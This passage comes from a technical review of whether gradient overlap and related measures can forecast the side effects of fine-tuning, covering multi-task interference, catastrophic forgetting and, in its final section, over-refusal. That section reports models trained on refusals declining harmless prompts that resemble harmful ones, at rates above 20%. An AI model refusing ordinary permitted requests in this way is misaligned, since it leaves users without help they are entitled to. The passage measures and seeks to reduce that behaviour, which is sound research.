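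Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). As Kurin and colleagues summarize it, tuning the fixed weights on the tasks' losses was enough to match the specialized methods. Kurin and colleagues suspect that methods such as PCGrad work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can do as well.

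These results weaken the case for removing gradient conflict during training. They don't show whether conflict predicts harm, because it could do so even if removing it doesn't help.

### Conflict and the final result

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) directly tested the link between gradient conflict and harm. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick line drawings. The target task was recognizing objects in one style, and the auxiliary tasks were recognizing objects in the other styles.

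They first trained a network on the target task for 25,000 steps. From that point, they repeatedly drew small batches, calculated the cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients, and took a single step using both. They defined the transfer gain as the difference in results on held-out target images between this step and a step on the target task alone. The cosine and the transfer gain were only weakly related, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

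Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting gradient slows the network's progress on its training data, which can reduce overfitting and so improve results on new data. To check this, they replaced the auxiliary task with L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls every parameter toward zero and is a standard way to improve results on new data. Its gradient often conflicts with the target task's, and they again found that conflicting gradients helped.

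The L2 control is good evidence that a negative cosine doesn't have to mean harm. The weak correlation is less informative, because one step can change an already trained network's accuracy only slightly and most of the cosines were close to zero, so noise could have hidden a real relationship. The experiment also didn't test whether the cosine at the start of training predicts the result at the end. A forecaster could avoid part of the overfitting problem by calculating B's gradient on held-out examples.

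Over full training runs, however, reducing conflict did little to prevent negative transfer on DomainNet. Average accuracy was 69.8% when each style had its own network and 63.0% when all the styles were trained together with equal weights. It was 63.3% with PCGrad and 62.3% with a method based on Du and colleagues' gradient similarity. Accuracy fell most on line drawings, from 73.0% with separate networks to 50.8% with equal weights and 50.4% with PCGrad.

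Jiang and colleagues' method, ForkMerge, reached 71.1%. It trains one copy of the network on the target task and another on all the tasks for many steps, then tests different blends of the two on held-out data and continues from the best one. If the auxiliary tasks only did harm, it can discard their contribution entirely. Jiang and colleagues found that merging at too short an interval could fail to remove harmful updates, and they see this as a weakness of methods that look only one step ahead.

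The cosine also loses detail because it sums agreement and disagreement over all the parameters. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared gradients from different wordings of the same instruction. The cosines were consistently positive, but for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs. Like the cosine, a count of sign disagreements needs a baseline. With five wordings and random signs, the figure would be about 94%, so 57% doesn't necessarily indicate severe conflict.

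### Trial steps and estimated training runs

Some methods predict more successfully by estimating the result of training instead of relying on the angle between gradients. Fifty, Amid and colleagues introduced one of them, TAG, in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021). While a network trains on all the tasks, TAG takes a trial step on A alone, measures B's loss and then undoes the step. The affinity of A to B is

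1 − (B's loss after the step) / (B's loss before the step)

averaged over the run. A positive value means that training on A tends to help B.

Because TAG takes a real step, it includes the effect of curvature. In the earlier example, B's loss rose by 0.1 at the higher learning rate even though the gradients agreed. If that loss started at 2.0, the TAG score would be 1 − 2.1/2.0 = −0.05, which correctly indicates harm. The full method requires a training run on all the tasks, so it can't forecast side effects from the starting model alone. But a developer could take one trial step on the starting model with little more compute than calculating the gradients requires.

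Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, estimate the result of a whole fine-tuning run. They note that gradient similarity is cheap but noisy, and cite earlier work in which it did not consistently match the results of joint training. Their method, Grad-TAG, has four main steps:

1. Train a base model on all the tasks.
2. Calculate the gradient of the base model's output for each training example and compress it by random projection.
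3. For any chosen set of tasks, fit a logistic regression that predicts the correct labels from these gradients. The fitted coefficients estimate how fine-tuning on that set would move the parameters.
4. Use the estimated movement to calculate the loss on each task.

The third step makes this method very different from a cosine. The regression keeps adjusting until it fits the data, so it accounts for errors shrinking during training. It also estimates how far the parameters will move in total. But it assumes that the output gradients stay the same as in the base model, much like the kernel calculation in the previous section.

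In experiments with 100 tasks, Grad-TAG's estimated affinities for pairs of tasks were within 5.7% of those from actual training and took 45 times less computation. For larger groups of tasks, the error was 2.7%, with 32 times less computation. On a very large network graph with 500 tasks, Grad-TAG needed 112 processor hours for estimates within 5%, while full training would have taken more than 8,000.

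These figures depend on the fine-tuned model staying close to the base model. Li and colleagues checked the straight-line approximation on two small language models, BERT and T5. The error was tiny when fine-tuning moved the parameters by 1%. At 10%, it was more than 1,000 times larger, though still small.

The base model must also have trained on all the tasks already. For a safety forecast, it would need to have trained on both refusals and chemistry questions. A finished chat model may come close, since developers usually train it on a wide mix of data, but this would need its own test. Grad-TAG's error figures also describe tasks in the training set, while a side effect concerns a task left out of it. A forecaster could use the same estimated movement to calculate the loss on B, but the error might be larger.

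### Whether tasks must share inputs

According to a 2026 paper, gradient comparisons fail unless the tasks use the same inputs. If that were true in general, gradient overlap could not be used to predict most side effects of safety fine-tuning, because refusal data and chemistry questions have few prompts in common.

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on tasks that each involved predicting one property of molecules, such as whether they are toxic to a certain kind of cell. For each pair of tasks, they compared the cosine between the tasks' gradients with the correlation between the measured properties, then reduced the share of molecules that had measurements for both tasks. When every molecule had both measurements, the cosines and the property correlations had a correlation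 of 0.79. This fell to 0.53 at a 40% share, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. Zhang and Cheng conclude that the cosine is unreliable below 30% and reliable above 40%.

The threshold is uncertain. Zhang and Cheng calculated the property correlations, their reference measure, only from shared molecules, so this measure also became less accurate as the share fell. They estimate that this caused about half of the decline. The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently. The text describes a dataset of drug side effects with 351 pairs of tasks and a correlation of 0.94 on complete data, but the results table covers at most 66 pairs and starts at 0.79. All the data are molecular, and Zhang and Cheng acknowledge that the threshold may be very different for language.

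Their theoretical argument, which is only a sketch, is that gradients from separate sets of molecules are statistically independent once the model is fixed, and so can't carry any information about how the tasks are related. This doesn't follow, because two random halves of one task's data have no examples in common, yet with enough data their gradients will point in almost the same direction. The cosine would correctly indicate that the tasks are the same. In the language experiments described earlier, Nayak and colleagues also found that gradient similarity tracked the loss on target tasks whose examples were separate from the training pool.

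A more useful result in the same paper comes from 66 pairs of toxicity tests that shared all their molecules. The cosine had a correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of training the two tasks together. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. Because the dividing line was above zero, many harmful pairs may have had positive cosines and so not counted as conflicting. This was not a forecast, since Zhang and Cheng averaged the gradients over the last fifth of a joint training run. But the pattern of cosines after the first pass through the data already had a correlation of 0.63 with the final pattern.

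The tasks here share inputs, which might help explain why the cosine did well on them and badly on DomainNet, where each style has its own images. But differences in inputs can also cause negative transfer. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) built two auxiliary tasks with the same correct rule but different inputs. The same main task could improve or get worse depending on which one it was trained with. Someone forecasting side effects wants the score to reflect such differences, since they affect whether B gets worse. Zhang and Cheng were instead asking whether the cosine reveals an underlying relationship between two properties.

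Wu, Zhang and Ré also found that interference between tasks depends on the size of the shared part of the network. In their linear model, tasks need not affect each other if the shared part is large enough to hold each task's own solution, but they can harm each other if it is too small. The degree of conflict between two datasets can therefore differ from one model to another.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

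Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, studied conflict between tasks in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had already learned to reason step by step. They trained it with LoRA on math, science, logic and code, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, they trained on the four tasks either mixed together or in separate stages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

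| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Supervised training hurt performance only when the tasks were trained in stages, a form of forgetting that the next section covers. Zhu and colleagues report an average drop of 23.1%, but this figure averages relative changes, and most of it comes from logic. The average drop is about 8 percentage points.

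They also trained on one task at a time and tested the model on all four, which is closer to narrow fine-tuning. The starting model's math score is slightly different here.

| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.0 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, math | 84.4 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Supervised, science | 74.6 | 43.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised, logic | 78.4 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 14.1 |
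| Supervised, code | 79.6 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 15.8 |
| Reinforcement, math | 85.6 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 15.6 |
| Reinforcement, science | 83.2 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcement, logic | 83.8 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 16.1 |
| Reinforcement, code | 81.6 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 17.8 |

Supervised training on science cut the logic score from 31% to 10%, while reinforcement learning on science left it unchanged. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the total parameter changes from the different runs. With supervised training, the cosines between the changes for different tasks were mostly large, from about 0.1 to nearly 1, although for a few pairs, such as math and code, the changes pointed in opposite directions. With reinforcement learning, the cosines averaged about 0.00001, so the changes were almost perpendicular.

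These measurements come from finished runs, so they may help explain the damage but couldn't have forecast it. Supervised updates were often similar across tasks and still did harm. Reinforcement updates were nearly perpendicular, yet training on math raised the science score by 7.6 points. These results don't fit a simple rule that similar updates help and opposite ones hurt. The first-order rule uses the dot product of A's update and B's gradient, not the cosine between the two tasks' updates. Two runs can move the model in similar directions and both make it worse at logic, for example by shifting it toward a style of answer that doesn't suit logic puzzles.

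The size of the updates may matter more. Supervised updates had an average length of 7.4, compared with about 0.03 for reinforcement learning updates, a ratio of roughly 250. The effect of curvature grows with the square of an update's length, so for the same direction and curvature it would be about 60,000 times larger for the supervised updates.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the reinforcement learning method, GRPO, builds its gradient. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO turns their scores into weights that add up to zero, so whatever the answers' gradients have in common cancels out and only their differences remain. From this they derive a limit on the dot product between two tasks' gradients, which depends on how much the answers vary. For supervised training, the limit depends on the full size of the gradients. Both limits apply to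 the size of the overlap, whether positive or negative, so a high limit allows strong interference but doesn't imply that it will occur or be harmful.

They also sampled gradients during training and found cosines of about 0.1 for supervised training and 0.001 for reinforcement learning. They then trained all the parameters on each task separately and added the resulting changes together. The combined model kept about 94% of the single-task performance with reinforcement learning and 65% with supervised training.

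Joint reinforcement learning can favor some tasks over others even when their gradients overlap little. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once. In one experiment, the squared length of the gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that of harder math tasks, although arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. When they gave tasks with larger gradients more training, average accuracy on the math tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0% for the largest model, though it rose slightly for one of the smaller ones. Larger gradients tended to accompany faster learning within a single task, but not across tasks. Similarly, a forecaster who ranks side effects by dot product may rank a behavior first only because its gradients are large.

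## Forgetting after training on a new task

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to it in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference. They taught a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it to add two, and it forgot the sums it had learned first. According to French's review *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1999), McCloskey and Cohen found the same sudden loss in a second experiment modeled on a study of human memory, and Ratcliff then confirmed it in networks of various types and sizes.

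Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that training on a new task changes weights that the old task depends on. Narrow safety fine-tuning poses the same risk to the model's general abilities, because it includes no old data to counteract these changes.

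Researchers hoped to predict forgetting almost as soon as they discovered it. French (1993) titled a paper *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks: Can It Be Predicted, Can It Be Prevented?* For many years, though, researchers worked mostly on prevention.

### Early methods for protecting an old task

As before, A is the new training data and B is the behavior the developer wants to keep, which here is the old task.

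Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned gradient overlap into a constraint on training. Their method, GEM, stores a few examples from each old task. Before every update, it calculates the gradient on those examples and requires that

g_A · g_B ≥ 0

for every old task. By the first-order rule, a small step that meets this condition shouldn't raise the loss on B. If the dot product is negative, GEM replaces g_A with the nearest vector that meets the condition. With a single old task, this is the same projection that PCGrad later applied to both tasks.

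Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks in a row, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with GEM and 53% for the same network without it. With five passes per task, the ordinary network lost an average of 40 percentage points on earlier tasks, while the network trained with GEM lost 2. But GEM recalculates the old tasks' gradients at every step, so its success doesn't show that measuring gradient overlap once, on the starting model, would have predicted the forgetting.

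Overlap has another weakness here. If the network has fully learned B, it's at a minimum of B's loss, where g_B is zero. The dot product with g_A is then zero too, whatever A is, and any damage comes from curvature. Elastic weight consolidation, the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, deals with this case. It trains on

loss on A + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where θ_i* is the value of parameter i after training on B, and λ sets how much protecting B matters. F_i is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's answers on B with respect to that parameter. Near a minimum, F_i approximates the curvature of B's loss, yet it requires only first derivatives. With λ = 1, the penalty is the second-order term from the earlier section, without the interactions between parameters.

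Suppose two parameters have Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.2 adds ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.002. The penalty therefore limits changes to the first parameter much more than changes to the second during training on A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on digit images whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. An equal penalty on every parameter protected them much better but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones. With the Fisher weights, the network could retain the old tasks and learn the new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in a paper with the same title and also found much less forgetting, with slightly less efficient learning of the new tasks.

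Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, asked what determines the amount of forgetting. They define it as the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs on B. They assume that the kernel, which describes how training on one input moves the outputs on another, stays constant. For a single new task, their result implies

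forgetting ≤ σ² × cos²(α) × d²

Here σ is the largest singular value of B's output gradients, which measures how much B's outputs can change when the parameters change. The distance d is how far the parameters move while the network learns A. The angle α is the smallest angle between the directions that affect A's outputs and those that affect B's. There is no forgetting if the two sets of directions are perpendicular, because cos(α) is then zero, or if the network already answers A perfectly, because d is then zero.

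Under this formula, greater overlap means a greater risk of forgetting, whereas under the first-order rule, positive overlap helps. The two are compatible because Doan and colleagues count every change in output as forgetting, including improvements. Their overlap limits how much B can change, and the direction of that change depends on the errors.

When a network was trained on fifteen rotations of the digits, its accuracy on the first task fell further when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix was higher. However, the analysis assumes a fixed kernel, and the kernel kept changing as the network learned the digit tasks.

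Doan and colleagues also noticed a flaw in GEM's use of loss gradients. An example that the network answers well has a small loss gradient, so GEM gives it little protection, even though the developer wants to keep that behavior. In their test on photographs divided into several tasks, forgetting was 31.4 percentage points with a faster version of GEM, compared with 22.7 with ordinary training. It was 8.3 and 5.4 with two methods that protect output gradients, which don't shrink with the error. The flaw would produce this pattern, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

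### Which examples a language model will forget

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict which individual examples a language model would forget. They fine-tuned the model for a few dozen steps on the right answer to a question it had got wrong, then tested it on 3,600 examples from its earlier training. It now got wrong between 1% and 10% of the examples it had previously answered correctly.

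The connection between what a model learns and what it forgets can look arbitrary. In one case, the researchers corrected a model's answer to a question about which kinds of research are useful for evaluation. The model then changed its answer on whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were duplicates.

On the research question, the correction lowered the logit (raw score) of "duplicates" by 3.78 and that of "not" by 3.38. This made no difference there because neither word was a plausible answer. A small part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words were almost tied. "Duplicates" fell from −2.23 to −2.63 and "not" from −2.30 to −2.56, which put "not" ahead.

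Jin and Ren used this to build a forecast. If x_i is the corrected example and x_j an old one, the first-order approximation gives

change in logits on x_j ≈ Θ(x_j, x_i) Θ(x_i, x_i)⁻¹ × change in logits on x_i

where Θ is the kernel. They compared four methods:

- The frequency baseline flags an old example if enough earlier corrections made the model forget it. It ignores what the new correction is about.
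- The fixed kernel method applies the formula with a kernel calculated from the model's last layer. This is the exact kernel if fine-tuning changes only the output layer.
- The learned kernel method replaces Θ with a smaller kernel trained on earlier corrections.
- The learned similarity method trains an encoder to turn each example into a list of numbers, then uses the dot product of two lists, plus how often the model forgot the old example before.

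The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the method flagged. A perfect score is 100. BART0 has 400 million parameters and this version of FLAN-T5 has 780 million.

| Method | BART0, output layer | BART0, full | FLAN-T5, output layer | FLAN-T5, LoRA | FLAN-T5, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
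| Fixed kernel | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Learned kernel | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Learned similarity | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |

The fixed kernel did well when it matched the training method. When fine-tuning changed more of the model, the kernel did worse than counting past forgetting. These results aren't a fair test of the full kernel, which Jin and Ren considered too computationally demanding to calculate. For the same reason, they didn't test gradient dot products in this study.

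Both kernel methods also need the corrected example's logits after the correction, so the developer must make the change before predicting what the model will forget. The developer still avoids rechecking all the old examples. The frequency baseline and the learned similarity method need only the results of earlier corrections.

Much of the learned similarity method's predictive power came from identifying which old examples were easily forgotten. On kinds of tasks that it hadn't trained on, it scored 50.1, just above the baseline's 46.2. Without the record of past forgetting, its score fell to 34.9. The forecasts were still useful. When Jin and Ren made a series of corrections to BART0, it lost 9.3% of its accuracy on old examples. Mixing in random old examples during training reduced the drop to 5.8%, and mixing in those the method predicted would be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%.

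### How plain gradient similarity did

Jin and Ren's later study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), examined whole fine-tuning runs instead of single corrections. They fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, separately on each of 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 passages from its original training data. They arranged the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each passage.

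Multiplying one number for how fragile each passage is by one number for how much damage each task does accounted for more than half of the variation in the table of forgetting. With three numbers per passage and three per task, the figure was at least 69%. Forgetting was less regular in newer models. Three numbers accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% in OLMo2.

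Jin and Ren used this regularity to predict forgetting in much the same way that recommender systems suggest films from a few ratings. After fine-tuning on a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 examples and estimated it for the rest from the patterns in earlier tasks. On a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, the method scored an F1 of 58.2 at identifying old examples that the model would now get wrong, compared with 6.4 for guessing. A simpler formula that added one number for the task to one for the example reached 55.8. The method needs measurements from the new run, although a variant takes them after the first 10% of the steps, so neither version can predict forgetting before fine-tuning begins.

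They also tested gradient similarity on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo. For each task and passage, they calculated the negative dot product of the two loss gradients on the starting model, which should be higher when forgetting is greater. Its correlation with actual forgetting was 0.061, so it explained less than 0.4% of the variation. The rank correlation was 0.052. Similarity between the texts predicted forgetting no better. When they used the dot products to choose which old passages to mix into training, the model forgot roughly as much as it did with randomly chosen passages.

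Jin and Ren also replaced the new task's gradient with the actual change in the parameters over the finished run, and the correlation was −0.003. The problem therefore can't be only that the starting gradient poorly predicts how training will change the parameters. Either the passages' gradients changed too much during the 1,000 steps, or noise overwhelmed the signal. Noise is plausible because they compressed the gradients by random projection and measured forgetting in a single run per task.

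The test was also harder than a safety forecaster's task, because it required forecasting the loss on one passage out of 140,000. A safety forecaster needs to predict only the average loss on a few hundred examples of the same behavior, and averaging would cancel much of the noise. The result is still strong evidence against using plain gradient similarity to predict which individual facts or answers will be lost.

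### Accurate small predictions and failed large ones

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, examined why a good local approximation can fail over a whole training run. They fine-tuned models with LoRA and plain gradient descent, and tracked 64 facts the model was supposed to retain. In some experiments, these were invented facts the model had just learned, and the new data contained more facts of the same form. In others, they were true facts the model could already recall, and the new data contained false statements about other subjects.

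Each question had four possible answers. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the most likely wrong one 20%, the margin is log 3, or about 1.1. Su and Zhang checked the margins every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check. Most runs had 40 steps and some had 80.

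They began each experiment with a reference run, which is one complete fine-tuning run with the training examples in a fixed order. They then repeated parts of it with small disturbances, called probes. A probe pushes the parameters slightly in one direction at a chosen step, replays the rest of the run with the same examples in the same order, and records how the margins change. The response coefficient for that direction is

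q = (margin after a push of +ε − margin after a push of −ε) / 2ε

with ε = 0.02. If a margin ends at 0.72 after one push and 0.70 after the opposite push, q is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. Su and Zhang used eight directions, taken from the gradients of the margins on the starting model. The coefficients then predict the effect of any small push that combines these directions.

This is a better local model than the overlap of two gradients because it includes both the immediate effect of a push and how the rest of the run amplifies or dampens it. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured margin changes was between 0.974 and 0.998 on new combinations of the eight directions. With random directions instead of gradient-based ones, the correlation was 0.057, because the effects were smaller than the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.

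Yet five predictions based on this model failed. Su and Zhang had registered each one in advance, with a criterion for success, and tested it on new data.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The probability of forgetting each fact | The average error was 0.060, above the limit of 0.05, and every error was a false alarm |
| Changing the direction of noise added to training changes the forgetting rate by 0.145 | The rate changed by 0.032 |
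| Drift in the response coefficients shows which facts have the largest prediction errors | The rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
| Two training histories that reach the same margins have the same range of futures | The futures differed |
| A two-dimensional summary of the gradients shows how runs will diverge | It predicted how far they diverged but not in which direction |

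The first prediction's failure matters most for forecasting, because only that prediction was about which facts the model would forget. It narrowly missed its target. The other predictions tested ideas about how forgetting works.

The failures occur mainly because the parameters move too far during training. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang checked the local model for parameter changes of up to 0.08. The typical margin was 0.71 and the typical response 0.50, so forgetting a fact would take a change of about 0.71 / 0.50 = 1.4, about 18 times the largest change they checked. Even the random variation from the order of the examples adds up to a change of about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run leaves the region where they checked the model.

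Local measurements alone provably can't predict forgetting outside the region where they are taken. Two training processes can behave identically inside a region, down to derivatives of every order, and still have completely different chances of forgetting once they leave it, so adding curvature to the forecast wouldn't solve the problem.

### Bounding the chance of forgetting

Su and Zhang therefore predict only an upper limit on the probability of forgetting, rather than its exact value. They take a fact that the model retained after the reference run and limit the probability that the model forgets it if the same fine-tuning runs again with the examples in a different order.

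The limit depends on four quantities:

- a is the fact's lowest margin during the reference run, minus 0.01 for safety. It measures how close the fact came to being lost.
- V is the estimated variance that random ordering adds to the margin by the end of the run, doubled as a precaution.
- c is the most that one training step can move the margin. It is finite because the training procedure clips long gradients.
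- R measures how much the response coefficients change during the run, converted into the largest effect this could have on the margin.

The limit comes from a 1975 theorem by the statistician David Freedman about sums of random steps that average zero:

probability of forgetting ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

The limit applies only if R is smaller than a. A fact is safe if its distance from being forgotten, minus an allowance for changing responses, is large compared with the random movement. Su and Zhang certify a fact if the limit is below 5%.

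Suppose a = 0.5, V = 0.02 and c = 0.03. If R = 0.1, the limit is exp(−0.16 / 0.048), or about 3.6%, so the fact passes. If R = 0.2, the limit is about 14% and the fact fails. If R is 0.5 or more, the formula gives no useful limit. A simplified form of the formula sets R to zero, which gives a limit of 0.7% in all three cases.

Su and Zhang tested the bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 new runs per condition. They counted a violation when the model forgot a certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The Azuma bound in the table also sets R to zero, but replaces the estimated variance with its worst-case value.

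| Rule | Facts certified | Conditions with a violation | Times the model forgot a certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bound | 81.0% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 |
| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 |
| Azuma bound | 17.3% | 0 | 0 in 24,688 |
| Any fact with R < a | 31.0% | 0 | 0 in 44,976 |

All 34 facts that violated the simplified bound had R ≥ a, meaning that their response coefficients had changed by at least the distance to the boundary. The margins of these facts varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the amount the local model predicted. The complete bound, which can't certify such facts, held in every condition.

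The last row suggests that most of the bound's predictive value comes from comparing R with a. Certifying every fact with R < a, without calculating a probability, covered more facts than the complete bound, and none of those facts were forgotten. The exponential formula adds a probability, but it is calculated from unreliable estimates. Even where R < a, the margins usually varied more than predicted. The complete bound held because the certified facts were very far from the boundary.

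However, the complete bound rejects many facts that would have survived. In the earlier conditions, about 53% of the facts that the simplified bound certified had R ≥ a, and most of these survived every run. This problem was worst for knowledge the model already had before the experiment, which is the closest match to a side effect. In the later conditions that used true facts, the complete bound certified 3% of them in Qwen3-0.6B and 10% in Llama-3.2-1B.

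The evidence has two limitations. First, a single condition could reveal only large violations, because a fact with a 5% limit counted as a violation only if the model forgot it in at least 8 of 32 runs. The pooled counts in the table are more convincing. Second, Su and Zhang found the pattern with R after looking at some of the results. They then registered two further tests with 43 new conditions, and the complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts in these tests. All three had R ≥ a, as expected, but they add little to the earlier 31 cases.

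Such a pattern can easily mislead. Another of their rules used the simplified bound only in conditions where the typical certified fact seemed very safe, and the Azuma bound elsewhere. It had no violations in the earlier conditions, but five in 31 in the main new study, one more than the registered criterion allowed. A condition can look safe on average and still contain a few facts with R ≥ a.

### Where the bound applies

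Su and Zhang calculate everything before the new runs, but they first need a complete reference run. Their method excludes facts that the model forgets in that run. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model once would learn more by testing the model after the reference run. The bound is useful when the same fine-tuning will be repeated many times from the same starting point, for example when a company adapts a shared model for many users.

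Even then, repeating the run may take less compute than probing it. If a fact survives all of 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that its chance of being forgotten in a run is below 5%. The probes took as much compute as 38 runs when a run had 40 steps, and as much as 68 runs when it had 80. Every probe replays the run from the push onward, and longer runs need pushes at more points, so the total number of steps grows with the square of the run's length. On that trend, probing a run of 1,000 steps, the length of most of Jin and Ren's runs, would take more compute than 700 full runs.

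The results also cover only plain gradient descent, not Adam. Doubling a push roughly doubled its effect throughout the run under plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam, after which the local model itself stopped being accurate. Su and Zhang didn't test full fine-tuning or runs longer than 80 steps, and all their outcomes were facts with four possible answers. A margin between a helpful answer and a refusal would be easy to define, but nobody has shown that the bound holds for one.

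A developer also can't safely assume that a similar run will give the same result. The number of times Qwen3-0.6B forgot a fact ranged from 0 to 233 depending on the random seed, even with the same data type and learning rate. When Su and Zhang rebuilt one starting model with the same settings, software and type of processor, they got a slightly different model and a different outcome.

In five of six earlier conditions, a much simpler measurement, the lowest margin in the reference run, identified the facts most at risk better than the simplified bound did. Like Jin and Ren's frequency baseline, it is based only on how easily the model might lose the old fact, without using any information about how the new task relates to it. A forecast based on gradient overlap should have to beat a baseline of this kind, because almost any fine-tuning may change a behavior that the starting model favors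 by only a small margin.

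## Side effects of training on refusal, sycophancy and unlearning

A model prone to over-refusal might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. The user only wants to stop a program, but the question is worded like a request for help with violence. Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it refuses.

XSTest, a widely used collection, has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, which people wrote by hand and experts checked. OR-Bench is larger. A language model wrote its prompts from words associated with harm, and several models then checked that the prompts were harmless. The set that Lu and colleagues used has 1,319 prompts. A model that answered every request, however dangerous, would get a perfect score on prompts like these, so researchers also report how models respond to harmful requests.

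The measured refusal rate depends on how researchers count refusals. Lu and colleagues mainly searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. For the smallest model in their study, this search counted 28% of the OR-Bench answers as refusals, while GPT-4o counted 30% and GPT-5.1 counted 35%. On OKTest, the three figures were 25%, 16% and 24%. A forecast that is off by five percentage points may therefore be at least as accurate as the measurement.

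### How refusals spread to look-alike prompts

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Although refusals made up less than 5% of the data, the two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests. All three also refused more than 20% of the safe prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

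To find out why, they averaged the normalized kernel size, which measures how strongly two prompts are linked, over 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It was particularly high between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and it stayed fairly stable throughout training. They conclude that the link already exists in the starting model and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't weaken it, so refusals learned on harmful prompts carry over to look-alikes.

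They then tried to weaken the link with their method, DCR, which adds a stage of contrastive training before the same refusal training. This stage moves the model's internal activations for harmful prompts away from those for look-alikes and draws the activations within each group together. It changes only the layers up to about the middle of the model and takes less than a minute.

The contrastive stage substantially reduced the kernel measure between the two groups, and over-refusal fell in all three models. In the table, "standard" means refusal training alone, and figures are percentages.

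| Model | XSTest refusals, standard | XSTest refusals, DCR | OR-Bench refusals, standard | OR-Bench refusals, DCR | Safe responses to harmful requests, standard | Safe responses to harmful requests, DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 7 | 66 | 29 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21 | 7 | 41 | 15 | 93 | 91 |

The OR-Bench results are better evidence than the XSTest results, because the contrastive stage used the XSTest prompts. One OR-Bench result is uncertain, because the paper reports 17% for the smallest model with DCR in its main results but 7% for the same settings in its additional experiments.

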